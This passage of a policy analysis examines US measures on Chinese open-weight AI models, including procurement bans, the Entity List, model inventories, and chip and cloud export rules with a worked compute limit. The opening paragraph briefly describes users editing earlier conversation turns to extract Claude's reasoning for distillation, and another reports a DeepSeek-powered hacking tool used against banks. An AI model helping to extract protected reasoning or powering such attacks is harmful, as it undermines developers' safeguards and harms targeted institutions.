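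By mid-October, Washington had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes narrower measures, including support for American open models and bans on government purchases of Chinese ones. American companies were also making distillation harder. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning.

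Zhou also notes that the government had not responded to distillation by adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. Doing so would have had limited value in a crisis, because a listing restricts what Americans can sell to a developer but doesn't stop the developer from giving its models away. Z.ai is on the list, but according to the House committee, NIST (the standards agency that includes CAISI) identified one of its models as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

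The committee also cites public reports of attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker used a hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy of the model, neither an American order nor a call to DeepSeek could have switched it off.

In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A ban would reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers, but criminals would ignore it. It would also be hard to enforce, because companies can rename a model and build it into other products.

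The House committee's November report advises finding out which models are running where, which may be its most useful advice for a crisis planner. If officials discovered a hidden flaw in a popular Chinese model, they would need to warn the hospitals and banks using it, some of which might not know that they use it. The committee compares the problem with Huawei's network equipment. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying the equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the latest investigation looked at how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models.

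### Chips and cloud computing

One argument for still planning around American power is that control over chips matters more than laws about models or contacts at companies. Any leader needs large numbers of chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. Export rules also don't require officials to guess who will lead. In May, the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese-owned subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever in the world they are, according to CM Trade Law (2026). The rules would cover a new Chinese start-up from its first day, even if US officials didn't know it existed.

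The department extended this approach to rented chips in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule measures this with a score for each chip's processing performance and sets the limit at 12 million for the data centre's customers from those countries combined. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

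12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H200s would take about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The limit therefore allows modest training runs but not the very large ones that leading American companies use.

Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department sees a higher-than-normal risk of people diverting chips from these countries. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire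 Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the new rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation.

This is a good argument for preparing chip and cloud controls whoever leads, but the two work at different speeds. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, while refusing to sell new chips might take months or years to slow a Chinese developer. Chip controls would therefore do more to keep a rival from taking the lead than to stop it in an emergency.

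American chip policy can also change quickly, as it did with the H200. The government now considers applications to export the H200 directly to China case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If the government approves many of them, Chinese developers will have more chips that no American company can switch off.

The November rule also depends on where a data centre's customers are based rather than which model they run. It wouldn't stop a criminal group in Brazil from renting chips to run a downloaded copy of a Chinese model. An American cloud company could refuse to serve the group, but only if it found out what the group was doing.
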